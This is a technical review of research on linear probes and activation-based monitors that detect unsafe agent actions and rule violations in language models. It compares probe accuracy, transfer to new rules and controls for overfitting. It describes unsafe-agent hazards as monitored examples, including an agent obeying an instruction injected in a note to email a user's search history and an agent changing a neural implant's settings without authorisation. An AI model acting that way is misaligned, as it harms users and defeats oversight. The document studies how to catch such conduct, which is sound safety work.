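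For harmful content, Jiao and Anderson used 258 pairs in which the agent had the same scenario and tools but behaved harmfully in only one case. The guards' outputs ranked more than 70% of these pairs correctly. The direction for harmful content was nearly perpendicular to the one for unsafe tool use. Unstable estimates don't explain this difference, because estimates of the same direction from separate halves of the data had a cosine similarity of 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama. Each direction also ranked the other type of pair less accurately than its own. A probe trained only on harmful content therefore can't be relied on to detect unauthorised payments.

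A single hyperplane can still weight both directions. Jiao and Anderson built a monitor called TACIT on this basis and trained it on six benchmarks of agent traces. Its simplest version is one linear probe with 5,121 parameters on Qwen3-4B. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the safe and unsafe classes.

| Monitor | Trained on all six benchmarks | Tested on a benchmark left out of training |
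| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, Qwen3-4B | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Best multi-layer version, Qwen3-4B | 86.2 | 65.7 |
| Linear probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 81.6 | 58.3 |

The best existing guard, AgentDoG-4B, scored 62.3 on the test data (first column) and 61.1 on the full benchmarks (second column). The first column favors the probes because AgentDoG-4B was not trained on the same data as they were. Fine-tuning all of Qwen3-4B on the same data as the probe gave 84.2, only 3.5 points more than the probe.

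In the second column, where the probes had no training examples from the benchmark being tested, the linear probe on Qwen3-4B was barely better than AgentDoG, and the one on Llama was worse. The Qwen probe's score on TraceSafe fell from 77.5 to 41.7. Much of the probes' advantage in the first column seems to come from learning each benchmark's definition of unsafe.

TACIT's best linear probe also combines the last token's activations with the average activations over the whole trace. A high score therefore does not show that the network carried the history to the end, because the average can include signs of an event from the moment it occurred. The matched-pairs experiment is better evidence on this point because it used only the last token.

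### Order or consistency?

Detecting that an action is inconsistent with its context doesn't always require knowing the order of events. In the matched pairs, the verdict depends on whether the call matches the tool's description, and the two could not meaningfully be swapped. But under the order rule, the verdict depends on the sequence of events.

Jiao and Anderson list the types of hazard in their benchmarks and say what decides each, but they do not sort them by order. Their descriptions suggest the following division for unsafe tool use. The counts are of labels on unsafe traces, and one trace can have several labels.

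| Hazard | What decides it | Labels | Does order matter? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Following an injected instruction | Where the instruction came from | 1,085 | Usually not |
| Mismatch with a tool's interface | Which tool the agent calls | 704 | No |
| Leaking private data | Which tool receives the data | 520 | No |
| Acting on unchecked or corrupted results | What happened earlier | 322 | Often |
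| Acting without authorisation | What the user had authorised | 287 | Often |
| Destructive or irreversible action | Authorisation and the earlier state | 113 | Often |

Order can matter for at most about a quarter of these labels. Many of the traces in that quarter probably contain no authorisation, so a monitor could catch them by checking only whether an authorisation is present. TACIT's results are broken down by benchmark rather than by hazard, so they do not show how well it handles order. A direct test would use pairs of traces with the same calls in a different order, such as "approve, pay, send receipt" and "pay, approve, send receipt", and read only the last token.

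Two examples show how TACIT's score changes during a trace. In the first, a user asks for a note, and the note contains an instruction to email a week of the user's search history to an outside address. The score rises from 0.31 after the request to 0.98 once the agent has searched for the note, before it has retrieved or sent the history. In the second, a patient asks for help with the settings of a neural implant, and the agent changes them without authorisation. The score is already 0.81 after the request, falls to 0.63 when the agent reads the patient's feedback, and rises to 0.90 when it changes the settings.

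An automaton for "no change without authorisation" would move to "broken" only when the agent made an unauthorised change. The monitor, with its threshold of 0.5, would have stopped the second agent before it did anything. Jiao and Anderson acknowledge that such an early alarm responds to the user's request rather than the agent's actions, and that similar requests appear in traces where the agent safely refuses.

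## Does a linear boundary carry over to new rules and new combinations?

The probes for agent traces lost much of their accuracy on benchmarks that Jiao and Anderson had left out of training. A new benchmark changes the tasks, the rules and the definition of a violation all at once, so the drop doesn't show which change caused it. There are three kinds of transfer to test:

- New tasks under the same rule. A probe learns the notice rule from refund traces, and the developer uses it on an agent that books hotels.
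- New rules. A probe learns from breaches of the notice and approval rules, and the developer hopes it will also detect refunds to the wrong card.
- New combinations of known rules. A probe learns the notice rule from some traces and the approval rule from others, and then has to judge an agent bound by both.

### The same rule on new tasks

*Do LLMs "Know" Internally When They Follow Instructions?* (Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues, 2025) paired each of five types of instruction with the same 100 tasks, such as writing a résumé or a joke about programmers, so that rules and tasks varied independently. The instructions were to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a minimum number of times, include a minimum number of placeholders in square brackets, or end with a given sentence. A program checked whether each response followed its instruction.

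The team trained linear probes to predict success from a model's activations at the end of the prompt, halfway through the response and at the end of the response. To see whether the probes carried over to new tasks, they trained them on 70 tasks and tested them on the other 30. For new rules, they trained them on four types of instruction and tested them on the fifth. The table shows the AUROCs, and the next paragraphs explain its final column.

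| Model | New tasks, end of prompt | New tasks, halfway | New tasks, end of response | New type, end of prompt | Type alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The probes predicted success on new tasks fairly well before the model had generated any text. Heo and colleagues conclude that models may "know" in advance whether they will follow an instruction.

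A simpler explanation for the probe's scores is that it recognises only the type of instruction, since success depended heavily on type. Phi-3 always used a word as often as the instruction required, but it ended with the given sentence only 14% of the time. The last column, calculated from the success rates that Heo and colleagues report, gives the AUROC of a classifier that scores each prompt only by the overall success rate of its type. This classifier has a higher AUROC than the probe on every model. If each published AUROC pools all five types, as the single figure per model suggests, then the good results on new tasks are not evidence that a probe can tell success from failure under one fixed rule. A separate AUROC for each type would show whether it can.

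The probe's direction had some influence on behaviour. When the team added a multiple of the probe's weight vector to the last layer's activations at the end of the prompt, the share of instructions that the models followed rose by 2 to 6 percentage points, for example from 58% to 64% on Mistral. Random directions lowered it by 2 to 8 points. The team fitted the direction on the same data used for this test, although a 70–30 split gave only slightly worse results. Moving the activations in the opposite direction reduced the share to 54% on Mistral and 60% on Phi-3, close to the results for random directions (56% and 63%).

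To find out what the direction represents, the team altered 20 prompts in three ways: changing the task, making the instruction easier, or rewording the same request. On both LLaMA models, rewording shifted the activations in a direction closer to the probe's than the other changes did, so the probe may respond partly to phrasing. But all 20 prompts used the instruction to avoid keywords, and the published example of a rewording replaces "keywords such as" with "including four words", which arguably changes the request.

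Even under a familiar rule, some violations are harder to detect than others. In the companion study *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that a model's internal states were a less reliable guide to success when the errors were subtle or the cases complex. For the notice rule, a probe that detects a missing notice might still overlook one sent to the wrong customer.

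### New rules

The probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.56 on a type of instruction missing from training. A probe that had learned only to recognise instruction types would score about 0.5 here, because the test set contains a single type.

More variety in training did not help. Heo and colleagues repeated the test with 23 types of instruction in eight categories, with 20 tasks for each type. At the end of the prompt, the average AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.57, depending on the model. Individual categories ranged from 0.12 to 0.94, but some of these figures come from very few examples. The 0.94 was for punctuation in Mistral, which followed only 6% of the instructions in that category.

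Rocchetti and Ferrara (2026), in *How LLMs Follow Instructions*, ran a similar experiment on somewhat newer models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 0.5B). Their nine tasks included writing a given number of words, producing valid JSON, avoiding a word and writing a positive review. They trained one probe for each task and a general probe on all nine. Averaged over layers and positions in the text, the single-task probes were 71% to 76% accurate, depending on the model, and the general probe was 63% to 72% accurate. Single-task probes mostly transferred poorly to other tasks, with a few exceptions such as Llama's topic probe, which was 78% to 87% accurate on sentiment and on avoiding a word.

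The two experiments seem to disagree about when the signal appears. Rocchetti and Ferrara found that their probes performed at chance before the response began, and concluded that models monitor constraints while writing rather than planning ahead. But they used a fixed collection of responses from four language models and existing texts. A probe cannot predict which prewritten response comes next from activations at the end of a prompt, so chance accuracy there is not evidence for or against planning.

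A linear boundary between compliance and violation appears to carry over partly to new datasets. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) computed a single compliance direction for Llama-3.2-1B by subtracting the average activations for violations from those for compliant texts. They pooled eleven datasets, covering regulatory cases, professional questions in finance, law and medicine, and unsafe content, and left out one at a time. The AUROC averaged 0.728 on the omitted dataset, compared with 0.849 when the direction came from the same dataset as the test.

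A classifier that only counted words also averaged 0.728. The activations did better than word counts on the regulatory cases (0.783 against 0.523) but worse on the legal questions (0.549 against 0.865). When the team left out all the safety datasets, or all the compliance datasets, the AUROC fell to about chance. The threshold transferred even less well than the direction, and using one threshold for all domains raised the false-alarm rate to between 77% and 94%.

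A probe that works on a new rule should also give a different verdict when the rule changes. Sadhu and colleagues tested this on regulatory cases that state a rule and then describe what a company did. Deleting the rule changed the average AUROC from 0.952 to 0.955. A guard model built to read custom policies did little better. It changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when the team replaced the violated rule with one that permitted the conduct, even though it correctly cited the position of the relevant clause more than 90% of the time. These detectors appear to respond to conduct that usually breaks some rule.

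The team then built 200 sets of two rules and two cases, in which each case breaks one rule and obeys the other. For example, one rule might require a company to delete data within 90 days and the other to keep it for at least 90 days. The company keeps the data for 30 days in one case and 400 days in the other. Compliance is then an exclusive or of the rule and the case. If the activations were the sum of a vector for the rule and a vector for the case, the equal-sums proof would rule out any linear boundary.

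Existing compliance directions had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.54 on these sets. The best probe the team trained on the new data, a small non-linear network on Qwen3-8B, reached 0.67. A language model that had to answer with one token scored 0.507, but the same model scored 0.849 when it could reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning took more computation and was tested on a sample of 40 sets, but the result shows that the model could solve the task.

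### One direction per rule

A probe can be accurate on every rule in its training data even if the model has no general direction for compliance. Suppose a model represents obedience to rule i by moving its activations one unit along a direction uᵢ, and a violation by moving them one unit the opposite way. Let the directions for different rules be perpendicular, and let each trace be subject to only one of k rules. The probe

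w = u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ

gives every compliant trace a score of +1 and every violation a score of −1. For a new rule with its own perpendicular direction, it gives both a score of 0, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Pooling the rules lowers accuracy because noise adds up, as it did in the violation count. If the noise in each direction is independent and normal, with a standard deviation of 1/2, a probe for a single rule is right 97.7% of the time. The pooled probe is right 84% of the time for four rules and 75% for nine. This is consistent with the lower accuracy of Rocchetti and Ferrara's general probe.

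When they removed the information that the general probe used, most single-task probes still worked almost as well. This also fits the model with nine perpendicular directions, where removing w leaves each uᵢ with eight-ninths of its squared length. The few cases of good transfer suggest that the directions for related rules partly overlap.

In the board game Othello, one linear boundary can largely separate legal moves from several kinds of illegal move. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves. A move can be illegal because the square is occupied, it traps none of the opponent's discs, or it would be legal only for the other player. They took positions from randomly generated legal games and replaced the next move with an illegal one, so that the legal and illegal texts differed in a single token.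 One linear probe separated legal from illegal moves with an AUROC of 0.94 and 89% accuracy. A second linear probe, which also classified the kind of violation, was 78% accurate.

The weight vectors for the three kinds of violation pointed in different directions, and every pair had a negative cosine similarity. This is partly because the team subtracted the average weight vector from each one, and vectors that sum to zero tend to point away from one another. The legal–illegal probe was trained on all three kinds of violation, so its accuracy could come from either a general direction for illegality or a sum of three separate ones. Training it on two kinds and testing it on the third would help distinguish these possibilities.

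### Truth under "not", "and" and "or"

Truth probes provide further evidence about combinations, because "the agent obeyed both rules" is a statement that can be true or false. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The statements ranged from simple facts ("The city of Paris is in France") to negations, conjunctions, counts and arithmetic. The figures below are for Llama-3.1-8B.

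Negation can turn a good probe into one that is almost always wrong. In layers 4 to 10, a probe trained on plain facts was nearly perfect on new plain facts, but its AUROC on negated ones was close to 0. An account by Bürger and colleagues explains how this can happen. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Apart from a constant and noise, the activations are roughly

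h = τg + τpq,

where g is a general truth direction and q is a direction whose meaning reverses under negation. A probe trained only on plain statements learns g + q. If the two directions are perpendicular, its score on negated statements is τ(|g|² − |q|²), which has the wrong sign whenever q is longer than g. (The product τp is the same kind of interaction as the readable XORs in LLaMA-2.)

Poulis and colleagues measured how the two directions change from layer to layer. At layer 7, q accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and g for about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33%. By the middle layers g dominated, and the probe trained on plain facts also worked on negated ones. A compliance probe could have the same problem with negation if it is trained only on requirements ("send a notice") and the shop later adds a prohibition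 ("do not send a notice").

The probe for plain facts also worked well on conjunctions, such as the claim that Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany. This is encouraging, but joining two unconditional facts with "and" is an easy case. Unlike with two if-then rules, a single linear boundary on the facts' truth values can separate the case where both are true from all the others.

An "or" of two facts is also a halfspace, but it needs a different threshold from "and", because when exactly one fact is true, the "or" sentence is true and the "and" sentence is false. One fixed boundary therefore can't handle both by adding up the truth of the parts. It can work for both only if the model has already computed the truth of the whole sentence. Bao and colleagues reported in 2025 that truth directions transfer well across simple logical transformations, but less well to general-knowledge benchmarks.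 Poulis and colleagues did not test "or".

A probe trained on two-city lists mostly failed to transfer to longer lists in a counting task. For statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", it had an AUROC of almost 1. On five-city lists, it reached only 0.57, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. For probes trained and tested on lists of the same length, most of the drop came between two and three cities.

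Poulis and colleagues attribute this to the need to keep track of intermediate results. The break also comes where the statement stops being linear in its atoms. "Exactly 2 of 2" means the same as "and", but "exactly 2 of 3" is false both when fewer than two cities match and when all three do. The verdict would not be linear even if a model stored the correct count and the stated number along separate directions. The true pairs (1, 1) and (2, 2) have the same sum, (3, 3), as the false pairs (1, 2) and (2, 1), so no linear boundary can separate them. A rule that requires exactly two approvals for each refund would raise the same difficulty if three or more managers could approve.

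Results were similar for arithmetic. A probe trained on equations with one operation did much worse on equations with two or three, and a probe trained on two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on three. Yet the one-operation probe averaged 0.96 on simple facts, negations and conjunctions, so the subject of a statement seems to matter less than how much the model has to compute. Equations with more operations are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues could not fully separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

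Changing the prompt can also disrupt a probe. When the team put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, the truth directions for simple facts became almost perpendicular to the original ones. Different questions in this format gave similar directions, and removing "Answer" largely restored the original direction. In some layers, probes trained without the question lost much of their accuracy on prompts with it. A developer who trains a compliance probe on bare traces may therefore need to retrain it after adding a question about compliance to the prompt, even if the rules stay the same.

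### Testing combinations

These experiments do not show whether a probe trained on several rules separately can classify the behavior of an agent bound by all of them. Heo and colleagues left the combined instructions out of their larger experiment because a response that follows one instruction and breaks another might produce mixed activations. In Cao and colleagues' classification, no move breaks two rules at once. Sadhu and colleagues pair one rule with one case at a time, and Rocchetti and Ferrara leave prompts with several constraints to future work.

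One older experiment covered several requirements at once, but all of the same kind. *Evaluating, Understanding, and Improving Constrained Text Generation for Large Language Models* (2023) describes a linear readout of how many required keywords a model has already used. Its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true number and an average error of less than 1. This is close to counting violations, but deciding whether a text obeys every requirement takes more precision, because the error has to stay below 1/2 to distinguish a text with every keyword from one that lacks a single keyword.

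A direct test could use six rules for the refund agent. Each training prompt would contain one of the rules, and half the training traces would break it. The test prompts would contain two or three rules, which gives 15 pairs and 20 triples. Half of the test traces would comply with every rule in the prompt. For each pair, the violations would be split evenly among traces that break only the first rule, only the second, and both.

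The balance matters because a probe can look accurate while missing violations of one of the rules. Suppose half the traces comply and 90% of the violations break the notice rule. A probe that detects only breaches of the notice rule is right 95% of the time. On the balanced pairs its accuracy falls to 83%, and it misses every trace that breaks only the approval rule. The researchers should therefore report accuracy for each type of violation as well as overall accuracy.

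Tests on new combinations should also keep the threshold from training. In the model with one perpendicular direction per rule, a trace that obeys both rules of a pair scores 2, a trace that breaks one scores 0 and a trace that breaks both scores −2. The AUROC for pairs is perfect, but the trained threshold of 0 is also the score of a trace with one violation. With three rules, a trace that breaks one scores 1, the same as a trace that obeys the only rule in force, so no single threshold works for every number of rules. This problem disappears if the activations move only when the agent breaks a rule, because the score then depends only on the number of violations.

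Some test traces should appear several times with different rules in the prompt. A trace that breaks the notice rule but obeys the approval rule is a violation if the prompt contains the notice rule or both rules, but it complies if the prompt contains only the approval rule. A probe whose output doesn't depend on the prompt cannot classify all three cases correctly. The traces should also include unneeded notices and approvals, because a weighted sum of the atoms fails on them.

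*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) suggests how researchers could obtain labels at scale. It tests 15 models on 4,527 prompts and uses programs to check how well the models comply as constraints accumulate. It measures outputs rather than activations, but researchers could run similar prompts through open models and save the activations.

If a probe trained on single rules fails on combinations of rules, two comparisons would help to explain why. The first is with a probe trained directly on the combinations. If that probe succeeds, the layer has a linear boundary for the combined policy, but examples of single rules are not enough to find it. The second is with a monitor that uses a separate probe for each rule and accepts a trace only if every relevant probe does. If the monitor works and the probe trained on combinations does not, the layer has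 a linear boundary for each rule, but the scores vary too much in size for one weighted sum to combine them.

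## Is the compliance verdict computed by the model or by the probe?

A probe can score perfectly whether the model computed the compliance verdict or the probe worked it out from simpler facts. Suppose a layer stores the two atoms of the notice rule, export and notice, along separate directions. A linear probe can then classify every trace correctly by comparing the two, even if the model never compared them. For both refund rules together, a linear probe on the stored atoms fails, but a probe with two ReLU neurons succeeds, as in Schockaert's two-dimensional example.

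Whether the model or the probe computes the verdict matters to anyone who says that a model "knows" it is breaking a rule, or who hopes to change the model's behaviour by intervening along the probe's direction.

### How many labellings a hyperplane can fit

With enough dimensions, some hyperplane separates almost any labelling of the data, including a random one. Thomas Cover's counting theorem of 1965 gives the exact number. Take n vectors in d dimensions and consider only hyperplanes through the origin. (A threshold counts as one more dimension.) If the vectors are in general position, meaning that any d of them are linearly independent, then the number of separable labellings is

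C(n, d) = 2 · [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)].

Cover and Efron trace the geometry behind this count to Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826. The proof adds one vector at a time. Each separable labelling of the old vectors extends to at least one separable labelling of the larger set, and to two if some separating hyperplane can pass through the new vector. Requiring the hyperplane to pass through that vector removes one dimension, so C(n, d − 1) labellings extend to two, and C(n + 1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d − 1).

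There are 2ⁿ labellings, and the share that is separable equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. If n = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads and tails comes up fewer than d times. Each is equally likely, so exactly half of all labellings are separable. For the four corners of a square, d = 3 because the threshold adds one to the two coordinates. The chance of fewer than three heads in three tosses is 7/8, so fourteen of the sixteen rules on two atoms are linear.

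Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 activations, so a linear probe on one layer has 4,097 parameters, including the threshold. By the large-sample approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a set of university notes, such a probe can perfectly fit about 98.5% of all possible ways to label 8,000 traces as compliant or non-compliant. The share falls to 50% for 8,194 traces and about 1.2% for 8,400.

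Real data are often not in general position. Sixteen points in general position in four dimensions would have 3,882 separable labellings out of 65,536, but the sixteen combinations of four atoms have only 1,882, because they are the corners of a four-dimensional cube and many of those corners lie on the same hyperplanes. If a layer turns the sixteen combinations into sixteen linearly independent vectors, all 65,536 labellings become separable. Such a layer has a linear boundary for the refund policy, but also for every other policy on the same atoms.

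A flexible learned projection can achieve the same with fewer dimensions, because a neural network between the activations and the final hyperplane can rearrange the training traces until a hyperplane separates them. (Kernels are less open to this objection, since researchers fix their features before seeing the labels.)

### Random labels as a control

Testing on new traces catches a probe that has only fitted noise, but not one that has memorised items that recur in the test data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this kind of memorisation with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that assign each word one of 45 parts of speech. Their *control task* gives every distinct word a random tag, which the word keeps wherever it appears. A probe can predict these tags in new sentences only by recognising words and remembering their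 tags. *Selectivity* is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| The same with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger probe scored only 0.1 points higher than the linear one on real tags, but 21.6 points higher on random ones. Dropout, a popular way to restrain a probe by switching off random neurons during training, did not help here, but reducing the hidden layer to ten neurons helped a lot.

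The probes' mistakes also differed. In company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the larger probe often labelled the word ending in -s as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe more often labelled it correctly as singular. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the larger probe detected signs of a plural and signs of a proper noun separately and combined them. A compliance probe could combine "export" with "no notice" in the same way.

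A good control preserves any structure that a probe might exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which hidden states from a model's reasoning would lead to success when patched into another run. Early states succeeded more often than late ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. The probes' AUROC was higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

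A suitable control for the refund policy would draw random rules on the same four atoms and test a probe for each rule on new traces. If the probes decode the random rules as accurately as the policy, the layer contains a general mixture of the atoms rather than a verdict on compliance. The model has probably computed something specific to the policy if a probe decodes it much more accurately than random rules of similar complexity.

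High selectivity doesn't show that the model computed the verdict, because a linear probe for the notice rule could be highly selective and still do the subtraction n − e itself. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless takes high selectivity to mean that the representation genuinely encodes the property. Low selectivity is also ambiguous, because the representation affects how easily a probe can memorise. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe based on prompting scored 74.48% on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones, although other tests in the paper suggested that it was the most selective probe. The paper questions the assumption that accuracy on a control task comes entirely from the probe. Hewitt and Liang's results support this doubt, since the same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags when it read ELMo's first layer and about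 65% when it read the second.

### Counting bits instead of errors

*Description length*, which Voita and Titov applied to probes in 2020, also reflects how much data the probe needs. For example, a sender might transmit the labels of 1,000 traces, in order, to a receiver who already has the activations. Both sides keep retraining the same probe on the labels sent so far, so each label takes fewer bits once the probe can predict it.

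Suppose half of 1,000 traces comply, and a probe can eventually reach 95% accuracy on either of two layers. Encoding a label takes one bit before the probe has learned the task and about 0.29 bits afterwards. If the probe learns the task after 50 traces on one layer and after 800 on the other, the totals are about 322 and 857 bits. The first layer therefore represents the verdict in a much simpler form, even though the final accuracies are equal.

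*Usable information* is the number of bits by which the best predictor from a chosen family reduces uncertainty about the label. If a layer stores two independent, evenly split atoms, the usable information about their XOR is zero for linear probes and one bit for a small neural network. Ordinary information about the input can't increase from one complete layer to the next, but linearly usable information can. If linearly usable information about the label is near zero in an early layer and high in a later one, the layers in between computed the label in a form that a linear probe can read.

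This test needs an untrained network for comparison, because random layers can also make combinations readable by a probe. When Hewitt and Liang put untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 96.3% accuracy, compared with 97.2% for the first trained layer, so most of the probe's accuracy did not depend on what the trained layer had learned.

### Baselines on the text

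The simplest check is to train a classifier on the text alone. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would solve a mathematics or coding problem, using activations from before it began its answer. They compared the probes with a classifier trained on weighted word counts and with question length. Some of their AUROCs are below.

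| Model and task | Linear probe | Word counts | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, mathematics, one answer | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics, one answer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, coding, five attempts | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, coding, five attempts | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.59 |

The highest score, 0.91, is only 0.05 above the score from word counts, while the 0.84 in the first row is 0.20 above. In the second row, question length predicts success better than the linear probe does. Without the last two columns, a reader would probably misjudge which results are stronger evidence about the models.

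The same problem can affect probes for rules, as Sadhu and colleagues' compliance direction shows: on average, it only tied with word counts. If a probe only ties with a text baseline, the model may still represent compliance, but the probe's score isn't evidence that it does. If the probe does better, the activations contain information that word counts miss, but that information could be something like word order rather than a verdict.

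### A harm probe with six layers

These checks matter for a recent claim about Llama-3.1-8B. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) trained a classifier to detect harm, using the final layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. Its F1 scores were 99.1% on WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0. They conclude that the model's hidden states hold safety information "organized in linearly separable form".

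The classifier used by Khatri and colleagues is a non-linear neural network with six layers, GELU activations and dropout. It takes 4,096 inputs, and its layers have 2,048, 2,048, 512, 512, 64 and 2 outputs. Khatri and colleagues report 12.6 million parameters, but the dimensions they list add up to about 13.9 million weights, with 12.6 million in the first two layers alone. A linear probe on the same activations would have 4,097 parameters.

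The probe's last step, from 64 numbers to 2, is linear, so harm may be close to linearly separable in the 64 features that the probe learned from the harm labels. This is very weak evidence about whether harm is linearly separable in Llama's 4,096 activations. The study reports no linear probe, control task or text baseline, any of which would have helped show whether the model or the probe computes the verdict. Dropout doesn't replace these checks, since it did little to improve selectivity in Hewitt and Liang's experiments.

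The 99.1% also comes from the easier part of WildJailbreak, its roughly 100,000 plain prompts. Khatri and colleagues left out the adversarial ones, so obvious wording may account for much of the score. On BeaverTails and AEGIS 2.0, the probe missed almost 19% of harmful examples, which is hard to reconcile with a clean boundary of any shape.

The results support the narrower claim that the final activations retain enough information for a flexible classifier to detect harm about as well as some guard models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The probe also ran in under a millisecond. The six-layer probe isn't evidence for the claim about linearity, but that claim may still be roughly right, because in Oldfield and colleagues' tests on other models, linear probes came within 1.4 F1 points of more complex ones.

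### Unrestricted maps can align almost anything

Researchers often try to overcome the limits of probes by intervening on the model. In *causal abstraction*, they propose an algorithm the network might be running, such as one with an intermediate variable for "the agent still owes a notice". They then look for an *alignment map*, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that certain coordinates represent this variable. To test the map, they run the network on one trace, replace those coordinates with their values from another trace, convert back to ordinary activations and let the network finish. If the output changes as the algorithm's output would, the network seems to be running the algorithm.

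Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test becomes empty if the map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
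- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If every input has its own activation vector, a sufficiently irregular map can act as a lookup table. It can identify the input, assign the value the algorithm would have computed and, after the swap, choose activations that produce the required output. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

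Their experiments also included networks that can't solve the task, which the theorem doesn't cover. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had a variable for the order in which the two names appear. An eight-layer neural network, used as the map, aligned the algorithm almost perfectly with a 410-million-parameter Pythia language model at every stage of training, including before training began. A linear map came close to perfect only on the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose as the model got better at the task.

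This pattern seems to favour linear maps, but Sutter and colleagues say they cannot justify that intuition formally. Linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network itself, so they too may have learned part of the task. Testing the non-linear map on unseen names was a more useful check, and its accuracy there was low. Anyone who claims to have found an automaton for the order rule inside a model should likewise test the map on new tools and requests.

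### Does the model use what the probe reads?

A model may compute a fact that has little effect on what it does. Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, studied this in OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, using instructions such as "Given an adjective, state its antonym." A linear probe on the activations at an instruction's last token, which they call *instruction vectors*, identified with over 98% accuracy which of eight tasks the model had received. This is not very surprising, because the tasks are worded differently. The experiment has no text baseline to show how well the wording alone identifies the task.

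To test whether the vectors affect the answer, the team replaced the instruction with a filler token, copied the instruction vector from a normal run into one or two layers at that position, and measured how far the correct answer rose in the model's ranking. Copying into two layers often produced a larger gain than the sum of the gains from each layer alone. For a question about whether an animal can fly, pairs such as layers 3 and 7 gave the best results on the smaller model, though each layer did much less alone.

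Their main measure, the reciprocal of the answer's rank, can exaggerate this effect. If one patch moves the answer from rank 100 to rank 10, the measure rises by 0.09, and if two patches move it to rank 1, it rises by 0.99. But the team found the same pattern in the raw scores that determine the ranking, so the measure probably doesn't explain all of it. They conclude that the layers interact non-linearly even though the vectors are linearly separable.

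Intervening on a compliance probe's direction at only one layer can therefore miss real effects. A researcher might change the activations along that direction at layer 3, see almost no change in behaviour, and wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the information.

Robots provide clearer examples of models that encode an instruction without following it. *Encoded but Not in Control* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used scenes in which a robot had learned to pick up one object, but changed the instruction to name another object within reach. In simulation, four control models went for the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of trials, and for the requested one in at most 13%. In the two models probed, a linear probe on the instruction tokens identified the requested object almost perfectly. However, those tokens included the object's name, so the probe may have recovered little more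 than the prompt.

In *Beyond Linear Decodability*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a harder test on *world action models*, which predict both a robot's movements and how the scene will change. They probed the activations for small patches of the camera image to predict whether each patch belonged to the requested object. The image was the same under every instruction, so the probe could succeed only if the model had linked the words to an object. Accuracy averaged 51.5% across layers and components, barely above chance, in a model that mostly ignored instructions. It rose to an average of 77.5% after further training on scenes where the same image came with different instructions.

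Ji and colleagues propose that two signals compete in the activations. A *prior* marks the object that the robot is used to picking up, and an instruction signal I marks the one requested. To isolate I, they ran the same image with a request for object A and then with a request for object B. Let Δ_A and Δ_B be the differences between A's and B's patch activations in the two runs. The prior and the objects' appearance are the same in both, so they cancel in

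I = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2.

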